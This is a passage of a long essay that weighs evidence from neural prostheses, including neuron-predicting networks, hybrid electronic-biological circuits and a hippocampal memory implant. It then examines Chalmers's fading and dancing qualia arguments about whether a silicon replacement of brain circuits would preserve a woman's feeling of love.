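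The signals also have to arrive on time. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews devices that stimulate the brain in step with theta, a rhythm of four to eight cycles a second that helps to organise memory. Engineers typically aim for a delay of 10 to 20 milliseconds between detecting activity and responding to it. At six cycles a second, a 20-millisecond delay makes the response about an eighth of a cycle late. But the region's own cells also took time to respond, so a device that computes faster than they did can make up for delays elsewhere.

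### How large a network one neuron needs

Computing the right signals would be easier if neurons were simple. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes a 2021 study in which Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complicated one neuron is by finding how large an artificial neural network has to be to predict when the neuron will fire. Such a network consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's answers match the examples.

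The examples came from a detailed computer simulation of a large cell in the rat's cortex. The researchers simulated more than 200 hours of its activity in response to random inputs, and trained networks to predict whether the cell would fire in each millisecond. A network with one hidden unit was enough for a textbook neuron that only adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. For the detailed cell, the first network that met their standard had seven layers with 128 channels each, and it needed the inputs from the previous 153 milliseconds.

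Most of this complexity came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. It lets much more current through when the voltage around it is already raised, so the effect of one input depends on nearby inputs. Its current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer and 43 milliseconds of history did about as well.

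The seven-layer network was very accurate by its designers' measure. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, the network assigned the higher probability of firing to the correct one about 99% of the time. But a second contains almost a thousand silent milliseconds, so a network that wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of them would add about two spikes a second, which is a lot for a cell that fires only a few times a second.

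According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable numbers, and four layers do nearly as well as seven. If each number takes part in one multiplication per millisecond, simulating a million such neurons takes about

1,000,000 × 9,200,000 × 1,000 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵

multiplications a second. A large data centre could do this, but it would use vastly more power than the brain's 20 watts, so for now the computing would have to happen outside the woman's skull. If love draws on half the brain, the region contains about 43 billion neurons and the total is some 43,000 times higher. However, most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that probably need much smaller networks.

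Beniaguev and his co-authors point out that a smaller network may work as well as theirs, which already ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it imitated. This partly answers Cao's worry about how much computation it would take to simulate the brain's chemistry, since a network can learn what a cell does without following every step inside it. But the simulation had already left out most of the chemistry, which is what worries Cao most, so the method hasn't been tested on it.

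The network also copies a simulated cell, so it inherits any mistake in the simulation. *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites* (Naud, Bathellier and Gerstner, 2014) tested a much simpler model on recordings from real cortical cells, but those cells received a varying current through electrodes rather than input from thousands of synapses at once. Beniaguev's fit leaves out dopamine, astrocytes and electric fields from neighbouring cells, and the simulated synapses never change in strength. The fit makes the computation premise more plausible for the brain's fast electrical signals, but it provides little evidence about the brain's other processes.

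### Artificial neurons in living circuits

One can also test an artificial neuron by connecting it to real ones. Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues (1992), in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, did this with a model neuron running on a computer board in real time. The living cells belonged to a small circuit that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. The board measured a living cell's voltage *V* and calculated the current that a synapse from the model neuron would have produced:

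*I* = *g*(*V* − *E*).

Here *g* measures how far the channels at the synapse are open, and *E* is the voltage at which current stops flowing through them. The equipment then passed this current into the cell, measured the new voltage and recalculated the current. The living cell therefore received roughly the current a real synapse would have given it.

In 1999 researchers at the University of California, San Diego used an electronic neuron to make up for missing living ones. In the California spiny lobster, a circuit of 14 neurons produces a regular rhythm that moves food out of the stomach. The researchers removed crucial neurons, which disrupted the rhythm, and then restored it by adding an electronic neuron made from $7.50 worth of parts (UCSD, 1999). Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000) published the work in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory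 rhythms*. According to the announcement, the next step was to gradually replace all 14 neurons, as in the philosophers' thought experiment.

The electronic neuron followed only three variables, whereas a living one involves hundreds. This is compatible with the finding that a single neuron needs a seven-layer network, because the two studies tested different things. Beniaguev's network had to get individual spikes right in a cell that receives a huge variety of inputs, whereas the lobster circuit only had to recover its rhythm. *Small Networks of Biological and Electronic Neurons* (Abarbanel, 2000) describes the lobster's neurons as chaotic when they act individually, which means that tiny differences in their state grow quickly. No device could match such a neuron spike for spike for long, but the circuit still produced its regular rhythm.

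Later experiments used circuits closer to the ones that matter for people. *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits* (2002) describes a circuit of living and artificial neurons that reproduced a loop in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. In this loop, other cells inhibit the relay cells, and the strength of the inhibition helps determine how much gets through. The researchers supplied simulated signals from an eye. When they raised the inhibition above a critical value, the circuit tended to oscillate and its output stopped following the timing of its input. In *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, Jung, Brauer and Abbas made a two-way connection between an electronic circuit and the spinal cord of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, and obtained stable rhythms.

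The newest artificial neurons are physically more like real ones. In 2025 a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported one that works at about a tenth of a volt, close to the voltages in living cells, and responds to signals from heart cells in a dish. Northwestern University's *Printed neurons communicate with living brain cells* (2026) describes flexible devices printed with electronic inks. The devices produce spikes with realistic timing and duration, and when researchers applied these spikes to slices of mouse cerebellum, the living neurons fired too. Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells* reports that the living neurons fired at the same pace as the artificial ones.

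These printed neurons could eventually make the surgeon's hardware smaller and help it use less power. But making a living neuron fire at a chosen time is much easier than replacing one, since a plain electrode can trigger the firing. The printed neurons didn't have to compute the signals a particular missing cell would have sent.

### A prosthesis for memory

The most ambitious test of the computation premise so far concerns the hippocampus, which helps people form new memories of events. The biomedical engineers Theodore Berger and Dong Song, the neuroscientist Robert Hampson and their colleagues have spent more than two decades building a device to do part of the hippocampus's work. Artificial ears take input from the outside world and artificial arms act on that world, but this device has to both receive and send brain signals, as *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories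 with non-linear dynamical modeling* explains. In that respect it resembles the surgeon's device.

Plus' *Maths on the brain* (2003) describes an early version of such a device. Nobody knew how the hippocampus prepares memories, so researchers stimulated slices of rat hippocampus millions of times and recorded the outputs. They then designed a chip to produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

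The later device copies the step from one part of the hippocampus, called CA3, to the next, called CA1. It records spikes from a number of CA3 neurons and predicts the spikes of a number of CA1 neurons. *Memory Prosthesis*, a review, lists the parts of the model, which fit together roughly as follows. For each CA1 neuron, the model calculates

*w* = *u* + *a* + *ε*,

where *u* is the combined effect of recent CA3 spikes, *a* is the after-effect of the neuron's own recent spikes, and *ε* is random noise. When *w* passes a threshold, the model predicts a spike. The team fits the model to each individual's recordings, and electrodes in CA1 then deliver the predicted pattern.

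In *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory*, Berger, Hampson and colleagues (2011) tested the device in rats that had to remember which of two levers they had pressed. According to PBS's *Inside the Memory Machine*, the rats were right 80% of the time without the device, 95% when it delivered the correct CA1 signal, and 75% when it delivered an incorrect one. In a test closer to replacement, the researchers chemically disrupted the connection from CA3 to CA1. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, the rats then succeeded less than 50% of the time without the device and more than 90% with it.

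It is less clear that the signals carried specific memories. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, patterns from trained rats improved the memory of other rats that weren't used to such long delays. Different rats might use similar codes for the levers, or the stimulation might put the hippocampus into a state in which it stores any information well. Love for one particular man would be much harder to convey than a choice between two levers.

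The first human patients had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. They saw an image, waited, and then picked it out of several. USC Viterbi's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports a 37% relative improvement over baseline, so someone who used to get half the answers right would now get about 69% right.

*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients With a History of Head Impact* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger test with 25 patients. Some received patterns from the model described above, and others received patterns from a second model, which identified the kind of image the patient was looking at. A few received both, in separate sessions. At least 15 minutes after the session, patients had to recognise the images they had seen. The researchers compared recognition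 of three groups of images: those paired with the model's pattern, those shown without stimulation, and those paired with either a random pattern or the pattern for a different kind of image.

| Patients | Model's pattern | No stimulation | Random or mismatched pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history of head injury (11) | 81.1% correct | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Repeated or mild-to-moderate injury (7) | 75.4% | 65.1% | 61.8% |
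| Serious head injury (7) | 80.5% | 70.6% | 60.2% |

The last column suggests that the right pattern helps and that current alone does not. But the groups were small, and the researchers left out images of buildings, for which the second model's stimulation always made performance worse. They thought the category was badly designed, which may be true, but leaving it out makes the device look better.

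Two years later, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one fixed pattern could help a patient remember every image of a given kind, such as animals or tools. The researchers calculated a four-second pattern for each of five kinds of image in each of 14 patients. Performance changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and image type, and got worse about half as often as it got better. In patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, performance changed in 37.9% of combinations, with more than four improvements for every decline. The researchers say their patterns were still not accurate enough for consistent benefits.

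Their hardware is also far from the scale of a million fibres. Each patient had one to four probes in the hippocampus, and each channel could deliver at most 20 pulses a second. The team calculated the patterns for each channel rather than for each neuron, because a single channel could pick up several neurons.

Progress since then has been modest. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review from May 2026, calls work on memory devices "still largely exploratory". Mo and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it is not yet established whether the benefit extends to larger groups and other tasks. They say eight patients have tested the original model, although the 2022 study had already reported 13. USC Viterbi's *Turning Memory Loss into a Distant Memory* describes a plan to run the team's models through implants that some epilepsy patients already have for their seizures.

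The device has not replaced anybody's hippocampus. It added pulses to living tissue that still worked, and the team had to record that tissue while the patients did the task correctly before building the model. The surgeon can likewise record the woman's circuits before removing them. But a device that improves a region's performance by occasionally stimulating it might be useless once the region is gone.

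Even a complete artificial hippocampus would leave the experience premise largely untested, because moment-to-moment experience doesn't seem to depend on the hippocampus in the way that the location premise requires. Henry Molaison lost much of the hippocampus on both sides in an operation in 1953. Afterwards he could form hardly any new memories of events, but he could still hold a conversation, make jokes and enjoy crossword puzzles.

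### Feelings from electrodes

Artificial signals can cause experiences. A cochlear implant turns sound into pulses and delivers them through around 20 electrodes to the auditory nerve, which has about 30,000 fibres. Many people with these implants can follow a conversation, although music often sounds poor to them. Voices tend to sound strange at first and more natural after some months, as the living brain learns to interpret the new signals.

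Surgeons have also produced emotions by stimulating the brain directly. They often stimulate the brains of epilepsy patients to find out which tissue they can safely remove, and the patients are awake and can say what they feel. In 2013 Fabienne Picard and colleagues described a young woman whose seizures began with a feeling of bliss. Stimulating the front of her insula produced a similar feeling. A middle part of the insula was among the areas that responded to a partner's face in Bartels and Zeki's scans. Stimulating the back of the insula can cause pain. In 2012 Laure Mazzola and colleagues reviewed more than 4,000 stimulations across the cortex and found that only about 1.4% were painful, nearly all of them in or next to the back of the insula.

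Some of these feelings are elaborate. When Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated part of the anterior cingulate in two patients, both felt that a challenge was coming and felt determined to get through it. They also noticed changes in their chests or heartbeats. They reported nothing like this when the researchers only pretended to switch on the current. In 1998 Itzhak Fried and colleagues described a 16-year-old girl who laughed and felt amused when they stimulated an area near the top of her left frontal lobe. Each time she gave a different reason, such as a picture of a horse or the people standing around her.

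It is quite possible that a well-placed electrode could make the woman feel a wave of warmth, and that she would attribute it to her husband loading the washing machine. But the electrode would produce the feeling by exciting living tissue, which wouldn't show that a device could replace that tissue. An artificial ear also leaves in place the parts of the brain that a person hears with. To test the experience premise, the device would have to take over tissue that the feeling depends on, which no implant has done.

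These cases show that the brain's incoming signals don't need a biological source. So if the woman's feeling depends on living cells outside the region, an artificial source of signals could sustain it. The experience premise is much harder to assess when the device replaces the cells on which the feeling depends.

### How much error is too much

No device could copy the region's signals exactly, and the region couldn't do so either. A spike that arrives at a synapse often fails to release any transmitter, and channels open and close partly at random. If the woman's circuits could receive the same input twice from exactly the same starting state, as far as anyone could measure it, they would send slightly different signals each time. We can write a neuron's response as

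*r* = *f*(*s*) + *n*,

where *f*(*s*) is the part that depends on the input *s*, and *n* is noise. Even a perfect model can predict only *f*(*s*).

Neuroscientists estimate how much of a response is predictable by presenting the same input repeatedly and measuring how much of the response recurs. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that artificial networks could account for essentially all of this predictable part at some, but not all, recording sites in squirrel monkeys. The networks had learned to recognise speech and had never been trained on the monkeys' neurons. However, the researchers counted spikes in windows of 20 milliseconds or more, which is far coarser than the timing a device would need.

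Turing's standard, that the device need only send signals the region might equally well have sent, allows for noise. But the standard has to apply to all the fibres together. Suppose the errors in *N* fibres each have variance *σ*², and any two of them have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average error is

*σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*].

If the errors are independent, *ρ* is 0, and with a million fibres they almost cancel out, so the variance of their average is a millionth of *σ*². If *ρ* is just 0.01, that variance is ten thousand times larger, about a hundredth of *σ*². A device could therefore do very well when engineers test one fibre at a time and still push the rest of the brain steadily in one direction. Its noise also has to resemble the region's, because living neurons share some of their noise and the cells that receive their signals may depend on that.

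The device's errors can also affect its own later input. If it sends a slightly wrong signal, the rest of the brain responds slightly differently, and the device then works from the wrong input. In the lobster's circuit this did little harm, because the neurons keep one another in rhythm. Errors could matter more in the thalamic circuit, where a small change in feedback near the critical value could switch the circuit from relaying signals to oscillating. How much error a region tolerates therefore depends on the circuits around it, and we can't determine it from the device's accuracy alone.

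It also depends on what we want to preserve. A lobster's stomach has to keep a rhythm and a rat has to press the correct lever, so researchers can easily tell when the device has failed. It is much harder to say how far the woman's signals could drift before she became a little less patient with her husband, or before the mathematician began to prefer uglier proofs. People's moods vary anyway, so a small change caused by the device might go unnoticed for years.

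### A device that has to learn

A device that matched the region perfectly on the day of the operation would gradually become less accurate if it couldn't change. The woman's original circuits changed with experience, mostly as their synapses grew stronger or weaker. If the device couldn't learn, she might always respond to her husband as she did that morning, whatever he did afterwards.

If *S* is the region's inner state, including the strengths of its synapses, and *I* is its input, we can describe the region by two rules:

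*O* = *H*(*S*, *I*)

*S*(next) = *G*(*S*, *I*).

*H* determines what the region sends out now, and *G* determines how the region changes. Beniaguev's network and the memory prosthesis both approximate *H* for a region that stays the same. The surgeon also needs *G*, or at least a rule that produces the same outputs in the long run.

Beniaguev and his co-authors suggest how a network could include some of this learning. Changes in a neuron's synapses would mostly alter the network's first layer. The deeper layers, which represent how the cell combines its inputs, could stay fixed. They add that neurons also change in other ways. For example, individual branches can become more or less excitable, which would alter the deeper layers as well.

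The living tissue around the device will also change. In *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit with the dynamic clamp*, Prinz and Marder added a model neuron to the lobster's stomach circuit. This slowed the circuit's rhythm, and over the following hours the living part responded by speeding up. The rest of the woman's brain might similarly correct small errors in the device, as the brains of people with cochlear implants seem to, which would help the surgeon. But it might also adjust to a faulty device in ways that move it further from what it would have been.

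Learning also limits what the surgeon can find out from recordings. The woman's husband is alive, so no recording shows how her circuits would respond to his death, or how they would change over the following year. Artificial networks can sometimes predict responses to kinds of input that weren't in their training data. Beniaguev's network was trained on random inputs, but it also predicted the simulated cell's responses to inputs that arrived together in clusters, and deeper networks were better at this. Those inputs lasted for seconds, though, and the cell's synapses never changed. To predict a year of grief, the surgeon would probably have to know the rules by which the woman's synapses change and the current strengths of a great many of them.

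## Substrate independence and the argument from gradual replacement

Suppose engineers solve all these problems, and the surgeon gives the woman a device that sends the right signals and keeps learning as her old circuits would have. Whether she then feels anything for her husband depends on the experience premise, and the best-known arguments for it come from Chalmers. Several other theses sound like the one he defends, but some of them give much less reason to think she would feel anything.

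### Putnam's octopus and Chalmers's principle

An octopus has a very different nervous system from ours, but it seems able to feel pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Putnam used such examples in 1967 against philosophers who thought that every kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. If pain were a single physical and chemical state, people, birds, reptiles and octopuses would all have to share it, and so would any robot or Martian that could feel pain. Putnam thought this very unlikely, so he held the thesis of multiple realizability, which Cao questions.

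In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis replied that the identity might hold for one kind of creature at a time. He compared it to a lottery that has only one winning number, though it was 61 last week and is 03 this week, because "one" means one per week. Pain could likewise be one state in people and another in molluscs. If Lewis is right, human love could still be a particular state of human neurons, and the octopus example doesn't support the surgeon's case. Real animals also all consist of living cells and differ mainly in how their nervous systems are arranged. Putnam's examples without living cells were imaginary.

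*Functionalism* is the theory that mental states are defined by their causes and effects. Pain, for example, is whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature cry out, nurse the wound and want relief. The philosophers Ned Block and Jerry Fodor compared mental states to mousetraps, which can work by very different mechanisms as long as they catch mice. If love is the state with love's causes and effects, the woman still has it after the operation, and the experience premise is true almost by definition. Many people think this skips the question of whether those causes and effects could continue without the feeling.

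*Computational functionalism* is the more specific view that the organisation that matters is a computation, so any machine running the right program would have the mental state. A common objection is that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Chalmers (2014) replies in *Mind Uploading* that a simulated computer is still a computer. Whether something is wet depends on what it is made of, but whether it is a computer depends only on how it is organised, which a simulation can preserve. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that experience also depends only on organisation.

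Chalmers defends a principle he calls *organisational invariance*. If a system has a certain experience, then any system with the same functional organisation (a functional isomorph) has an experience of exactly the same quality. This is a precise form of substrate independence. Chalmers thinks a law of nature connects experience to organisation, but he doesn't claim that experience is nothing more than organisation. He argues that the actual laws of nature very probably rule out an unfeeling isomorph. He doesn't try to prove that one is inconceivable, because he thinks a world with a different law can be described without contradiction.

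The principle is also conditional, since it concerns what a functional isomorph would experience if one existed. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that it could be true even if only neurons and their supporting cells could have a conscious brain's organisation. Cao can therefore accept the principle, but if she is right about materials, the surgeon has no device to apply it to. The principle also doesn't directly cover a device that matches the old circuits only in its inputs and outputs, because such a device isn't an isomorph of them.

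### One neuron after another

Critics of functionalism have often argued from strange examples. Block imagined the population of China organised to work like a brain, and thought it bizarre to suppose this would produce a group mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. Because intuitions about odd systems settle little, he starts with an ordinary conscious person and changes her a little at a time.

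Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a handout for philosophy students, reduces the first argument to two premises. In slightly different words, they are:

1. If a functional isomorph of a conscious person could lack experience, then a person's experience could fade away while her functional organisation stayed the same.
2. Experience could not fade away like that.

It follows that no functional isomorph of a conscious person lacks experience. "Could" here means "could, given the laws of nature".

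One argument for the first premise starts by assuming that a complete silicon isomorph of the woman would feel nothing. The surgeon then turns her into that isomorph by replacing all of her neurons, about 86 billion, one at a time. Each chip does everything its neuron did for the neighbouring cells, and if astrocytes matter, chips replace them as well. At every stage, her brain has the same organisation as it would have had without the surgery. She still smiles when her husband comes in, and if he asks, she says that she adores him. But she feels a great deal at the start and, by assumption, nothing at the end, so her experience must have disappeared along the way, either all at once or gradually.

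Suppose the woman has a feeling as warm as any she has ever had, and it vanishes with the rest of her experience when the surgeon replaces neuron number 40 billion. Chalmers gives several reasons to doubt that this could happen. The surgeon could turn her whole inner life on and off by swapping that one cell back and forth. It would also be arbitrary for experience to end at that neuron rather than another. And he says that one quantity depends continuously on another in every fundamental law we know of, so a law that made experience vanish suddenly would be unlike the rest. Chalmers adds that the surgeon could replace the crucial part in ten smaller pieces. Experience would then either fade over the ten steps or vanish at one of them. If it vanished at one, the surgeon could divide that piece again, and if this kept happening, the woman's entire experience would eventually depend on a few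 molecules.

Large effects can have small causes, though, and two philosophers, Sebastián and Martínez, used this fact in 2024 to defend sudden loss. Mogensen describes their model. Let *H* be how vivid a person's experience is, let *L* be a number that falls as fewer of her neurons remain active, and let

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵.

Vividness settles at a level where the right-hand side is zero. When *L* is 0, it can settle at 1. As *L* falls to −¼, that level drops to about 0.71. Below −¼ the only level is 0, so replacing one more neuron can end an experience that was still fairly vivid. The equation for sudden mathematical insight behaves in much the same way.

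Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that the vividness of experience follows such an equation. He also notes that *H* still changes continuously over time. As *H* falls from 0.71 to 0, it passes through every value in between, so the woman would have a period, perhaps a very short one, in which she felt faintly but claimed to feel strongly. The model therefore makes the fading faster, but still gradual.

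### The person halfway

If experience fades gradually, at some stage the woman still feels something, but much less than she used to. Chalmers describes Joe, who is halfway through such a replacement and is watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he sees a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise, which he hears as a distant rumble, and about a throbbing headache, which he feels as the mildest twinge. At the same stage, the woman tells a friend that she is flooded with tenderness when she feels only a slight fondness.

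She isn't lying, because her judgements come from the same pattern of cause and effect as before. On a functional account of belief, she believes what she says. Her mistake also extends well beyond love, because all her experiences of seeing, hearing and remembering have faded too. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a conscious person who reasons perfectly well could be wrong about nearly everything she experiences and be unable to find out.

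Experience often fades in ordinary life, but other things change with it. People who are falling asleep don't usually judge that they are wide awake. A dog has a poorer experience of colour than we do, and it is also worse at telling colours apart. When affection fades in a marriage, the partners may talk less in the evenings or forget to ask how the interview went, even if neither admits the loss. The woman's feeling fades without any such change, and she still asks about the interview as attentively as ever.

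Chalmers concludes that her experience doesn't fade. Since it doesn't vanish suddenly either, it must remain after the last neuron is replaced, and the silicon isomorph feels what she felt. He doesn't regard this as a proof, because someone can still accept sudden loss or gradual fading. He aims to show how much else they would then have to accept. His critics mostly answer that people are often badly wrong about their own experience, or that there may be no definite fact about whether she is conscious halfway through.

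### A voice that goes on speaking

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined the same operation but supposed that the patient's experience might shrink as the silicon goes in, without his being able to tell anyone. When doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Eventually he has no experience left, though his behaviour hasn't changed.

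On this account, the halfway woman looks at her husband, notices with horror that she feels nothing, and hears herself tell him that she loves him. If this could happen, Chalmers's argument would fail, because he assumed that a person whose experience faded would go on believing it was vivid.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the woman could account for her new belief. He says that, unless one is a very strong kind of dualist, a change in what someone believes has to involve some change in how she works, even if it never affects her behaviour. The horrified woman has a new belief, emotion and desire to cry out, but her organisation is the same as it would have been without the operation. Her remaining neurons are doing what they would have done without it, when they would have helped her think fondly of her husband. Searle can't place the horror in the silicon either, because he raised the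 case to show that experience might not survive there. Chalmers thinks the horror would have to come from some magical interaction between neurons and chips that left no trace in the activity of either.

The reply is even clearer when the surgeon replaces only one region, because the rest of the brain and body (*R* in the earlier equation) is then in exactly the state it would have been in with the old circuits. If the same cells in the same state could support contentment in one case and silent panic in the other, beliefs and feelings would not depend on the brain's state at all. Davidson's replica suggests that two identical brains can have thoughts about different people because their histories differ, but it is much harder to believe that one could be panicking while the other is calm.

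Searle also suggested that the silicon might leave the patient paralysed or otherwise impaired. That may well happen, but it wouldn't count against organisational invariance, because the principle covers only devices that reproduce the brain's organisation, and a device that paralyses people has failed to do so. So a critic who accepts that the device works, but thinks it takes away the woman's love, should expect her to be cheerful and to say sincerely, but mistakenly, that she still feels love.

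### Heaps, uncomputable neurons and crowded skulls

Chalmers's argument proceeds one neuron at a time, so one might suspect him of reasoning that because replacing one neuron never ends a person's experience, replacing all of them can't either. This looks like a well-known fallacy. The same reasoning would "prove" that a single grain of sand is a heap, because a million grains make a heap and removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap.

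The argument about the heap works only by ignoring the vague cases in the middle, whereas Chalmers examines the middle directly. He allows that there might be a continuous series of cases between full experience and none. He rejects the halfway person because of the mistake she would be making about her own experience, not because each step is small. If he is wrong about how bad that mistake would be, his argument fails, but for a different reason than the argument about the heap.

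A second objection is that no chip could replace certain neurons because what they do is uncomputable. Penrose would say this of at least some of a mathematician's neurons. Chalmers sees little evidence for it, and replies that the principle would hold even if it were true. If silicon can't reproduce what neurons do, the surgeon has no device to implant, but there are also no silicon isomorphs whose experience could differ from ours.

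Gradual replacement might also be impossible for a practical reason, such as a lack of space in the skull for all the chips. Chalmers expects that it would still be possible between some pairs of systems, even if not between a brain and a computer. It would be very odd to limit organisational invariance to those pairs, because what a system feels would then depend on practical constraints such as the space available for surgery.

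### A second circuit and a switch

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that an isomorph has some experience, not that it has the same experience as the original. Perhaps the woman with the device still feels something when her husband walks in, but it feels the way amusement used to feel, or like nothing any human has felt before. She would still call it tenderness. Considering the intermediate stages doesn't rule this out, because none of them requires her to make an absurd mistake. At each stage she has a strong feeling and says that she does.

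Chalmers first sets out his second argument for this case using colours. He supposes that he sees red when he looks at an apple, that his silicon isomorph sees blue, and that a surgeon replaces his brain with silicon in ten equal steps. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable changes couldn't lead from one to the other, so at least one step must change the experience by an amount a person could notice. In general, if two experiences differ by an amount *D*, and the surgeon gets from one to the other in *N* steps, at least one step makes a difference of *D*/*N* or more.

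In this thought experiment, one step of the replacement makes a noticeable difference to the person's experience. The surgeon builds the silicon circuit for that step and installs it beside the neural circuit it copies, with a switch that determines which circuit affects the rest of the brain. Both circuits always receive the same incoming signals, so their states stay matched. While the neural circuit is connected, the person sees a red apple. When the surgeon flips the switch, the silicon circuit takes over and, by assumption, the apple looks blue. The surgeon can flip the switch back and forth, making the apple alternate between red and blue in the person's experience.

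The person notices nothing, because his organisation after each flip is the same as if nobody had touched the switch. He can't give a start or lose his train of thought, since either would change that organisation. Chalmers thinks it quite implausible that someone could stare at an apple with full attention, see it change from red to blue and back, and fail to notice. Chalmers concludes that the colour never changes. The same reasoning applies if the circuit is supposed to have no experience at all, in which case the person's experience would go from vivid to faint and back.

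Chalmers adds that rejecting the conclusion has an unsettling consequence. The molecules in a living brain change constantly while its cells keep doing the same jobs. If experience could depend on such details, ours might be changing right now without our noticing. A critic can reply that neurons with new molecules are still neurons, and that only a change as large as the one to silicon makes a difference. Chalmers sees no principled reason to draw the line there, so the critic has to give one.

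### Switching tenderness, and switching insight

Suppose a surgeon has built a silicon copy of a brain circuit that a woman's feeling of warmth toward her husband depends on, and can switch between the circuit and the copy. The surgeon switches to the copy while she is telling her husband that she'll miss him next week. If silicon can't support the feeling, her warmth stops mid-sentence and returns when the surgeon switches back. Yet she doesn't hesitate, and she would say afterwards that she had felt warm the whole time. Chalmers would agree with her that the warmth never stopped.

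This is much closer to the operation in the original example than neuron-by-neuron replacement is, because the surgeon exchanges a whole set of circuits at once, without billions of intermediate stages. Chalmers remarks that if the experience of colour depends mostly on a small area of visual cortex, one could exchange that area with a single flip of the switch. The person whose circuits are switched is also plainly conscious. Chalmers admits that it might not be so absurd for a brain made entirely of silicon to be wrong about its experience, because there may be nobody there to be wrong. But the woman still has most of her living brain. Critics presumably agree that she sees the washing machine and feels the floor under her feet, yet they have to say that she is wrong about one feeling.

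Mogensen considers a similar case, in which the surgeon begins by replacing all the neurons that carry visual information. If the result were a person who had every kind of experience except sight but insisted that he could see, Mogensen thinks the fading argument would be "alive and kicking". His own reply to the argument requires that an experience can't lose one of its parts in this way.

However, the switch is less decisive for love than for colour. People would notice if an apple turned blue, but they pay little attention to their affection, which rises and falls all day. Chalmers admits that his argument doesn't directly cover experiences on the fringes of attention. He thinks it would be strange if these depended on the material while the ones we attend to did not. But much of what love feels like may be on the fringes, such as the sense of ease that the woman has at home and would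 probably notice only if it disappeared.

The size of the circuits matters too. Chalmers starts with a tenth of the brain and suggests that it could be as much as a fifth or a quarter. If the surgeon switched half the brain at once, that might create a new person, whom we wouldn't expect to notice any change. The circuits for love may well take up more than a quarter of the brain, so the surgeon might need several switches. Bartels and Zeki's volunteers rated their love for their partners about 4.3 points higher than their love for their friends, on a nine-point scale. If ten switches turned the woman's love for her husband into what she feels for a friend, each could lower it by as little as 0.43 points, and it isn't obvious that anyone would notice a change that small.

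The surgeon can reduce this problem by looking for the circuits that matter most. If one circuit accounts for most of the woman's tenderness, flipping its switch alone should change the feeling greatly, unless the feeling survives in silicon. If no such circuit exists, the fading argument works better. After ten flips the woman would feel mild friendship but claim to feel devotion, which is a serious mistake about her present state even if she could not have noticed any single step.

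The mathematician's case raises a different difficulty, which is timing. Suppose he is staring at the square of dots, about to see why the odd numbers fit together, and the surgeon switches a circuit he needs for this to silicon just before he gets there. He says "oh, I see", shades in the L-shaped borders, and looks pleased. If the silicon supports no experience, he never had the feeling of suddenly seeing. A critic then has to accept the odd conclusion that he sincerely reports a feeling that never occurred. But the switch argument depends on his failing to notice a change in his experience, and here the feeling hadn't started before the switch, so it couldn't have changed.

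It would be better to run the test after the mathematician has understood. He holds the whole picture in mind, with each border wrapped around the last, while the surgeon flips the switch back and forth. If understanding has an experience of its own, as Strawson thought, that experience should come and go while the dots look the same. If Prinz is right that there is only imagery, pleasure and confidence, the switch can turn something off only if these depend on the circuit. In either case, Chalmers would expect the mathematician's experience to stay the same.

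Somebody might one day build such a switch, and Chalmers says we already know what the person connected to it would report. He thinks the report would not be proof but would be hard to dispute seriously. But his critics expect the same report, so hearing it should not change anyone's mind, although it probably would. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously believe that these friends and relatives lack consciousness. He may well be right about what people will believe, but they could be mistaken.

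In 1995 Chalmers thought the switch was the stronger of his two arguments, and called dancing qualia "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" than fading ones. According to Mogensen, he now thinks the fading argument is stronger. That fits *Mind Uploading*, where he uses gradual replacement to argue that experience survives, and mentions the switch only when he asks whether experience stays exactly the same. One reason to agree with his later view is that noticing a flip requires memory. The woman has to compare what she feels now with what she felt a moment ago, and she might be right about her present feeling but wrong about the earlier one. In the fading argument she only has to judge what she feels for her husband at that moment, and she gets it wrong.

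## Whether anyone would notice if the feeling had gone

The fading and switch arguments both depend on how well people know their own experience. Chalmers claims that in every familiar case, conscious beings can generally judge their experience accurately unless they are distracted or irrational. He presents this as an observed fact about people, so evidence can count against it. If the claim doesn't hold for the woman with the device, her warmth towards her husband could disappear while she went on sincerely saying she felt it.

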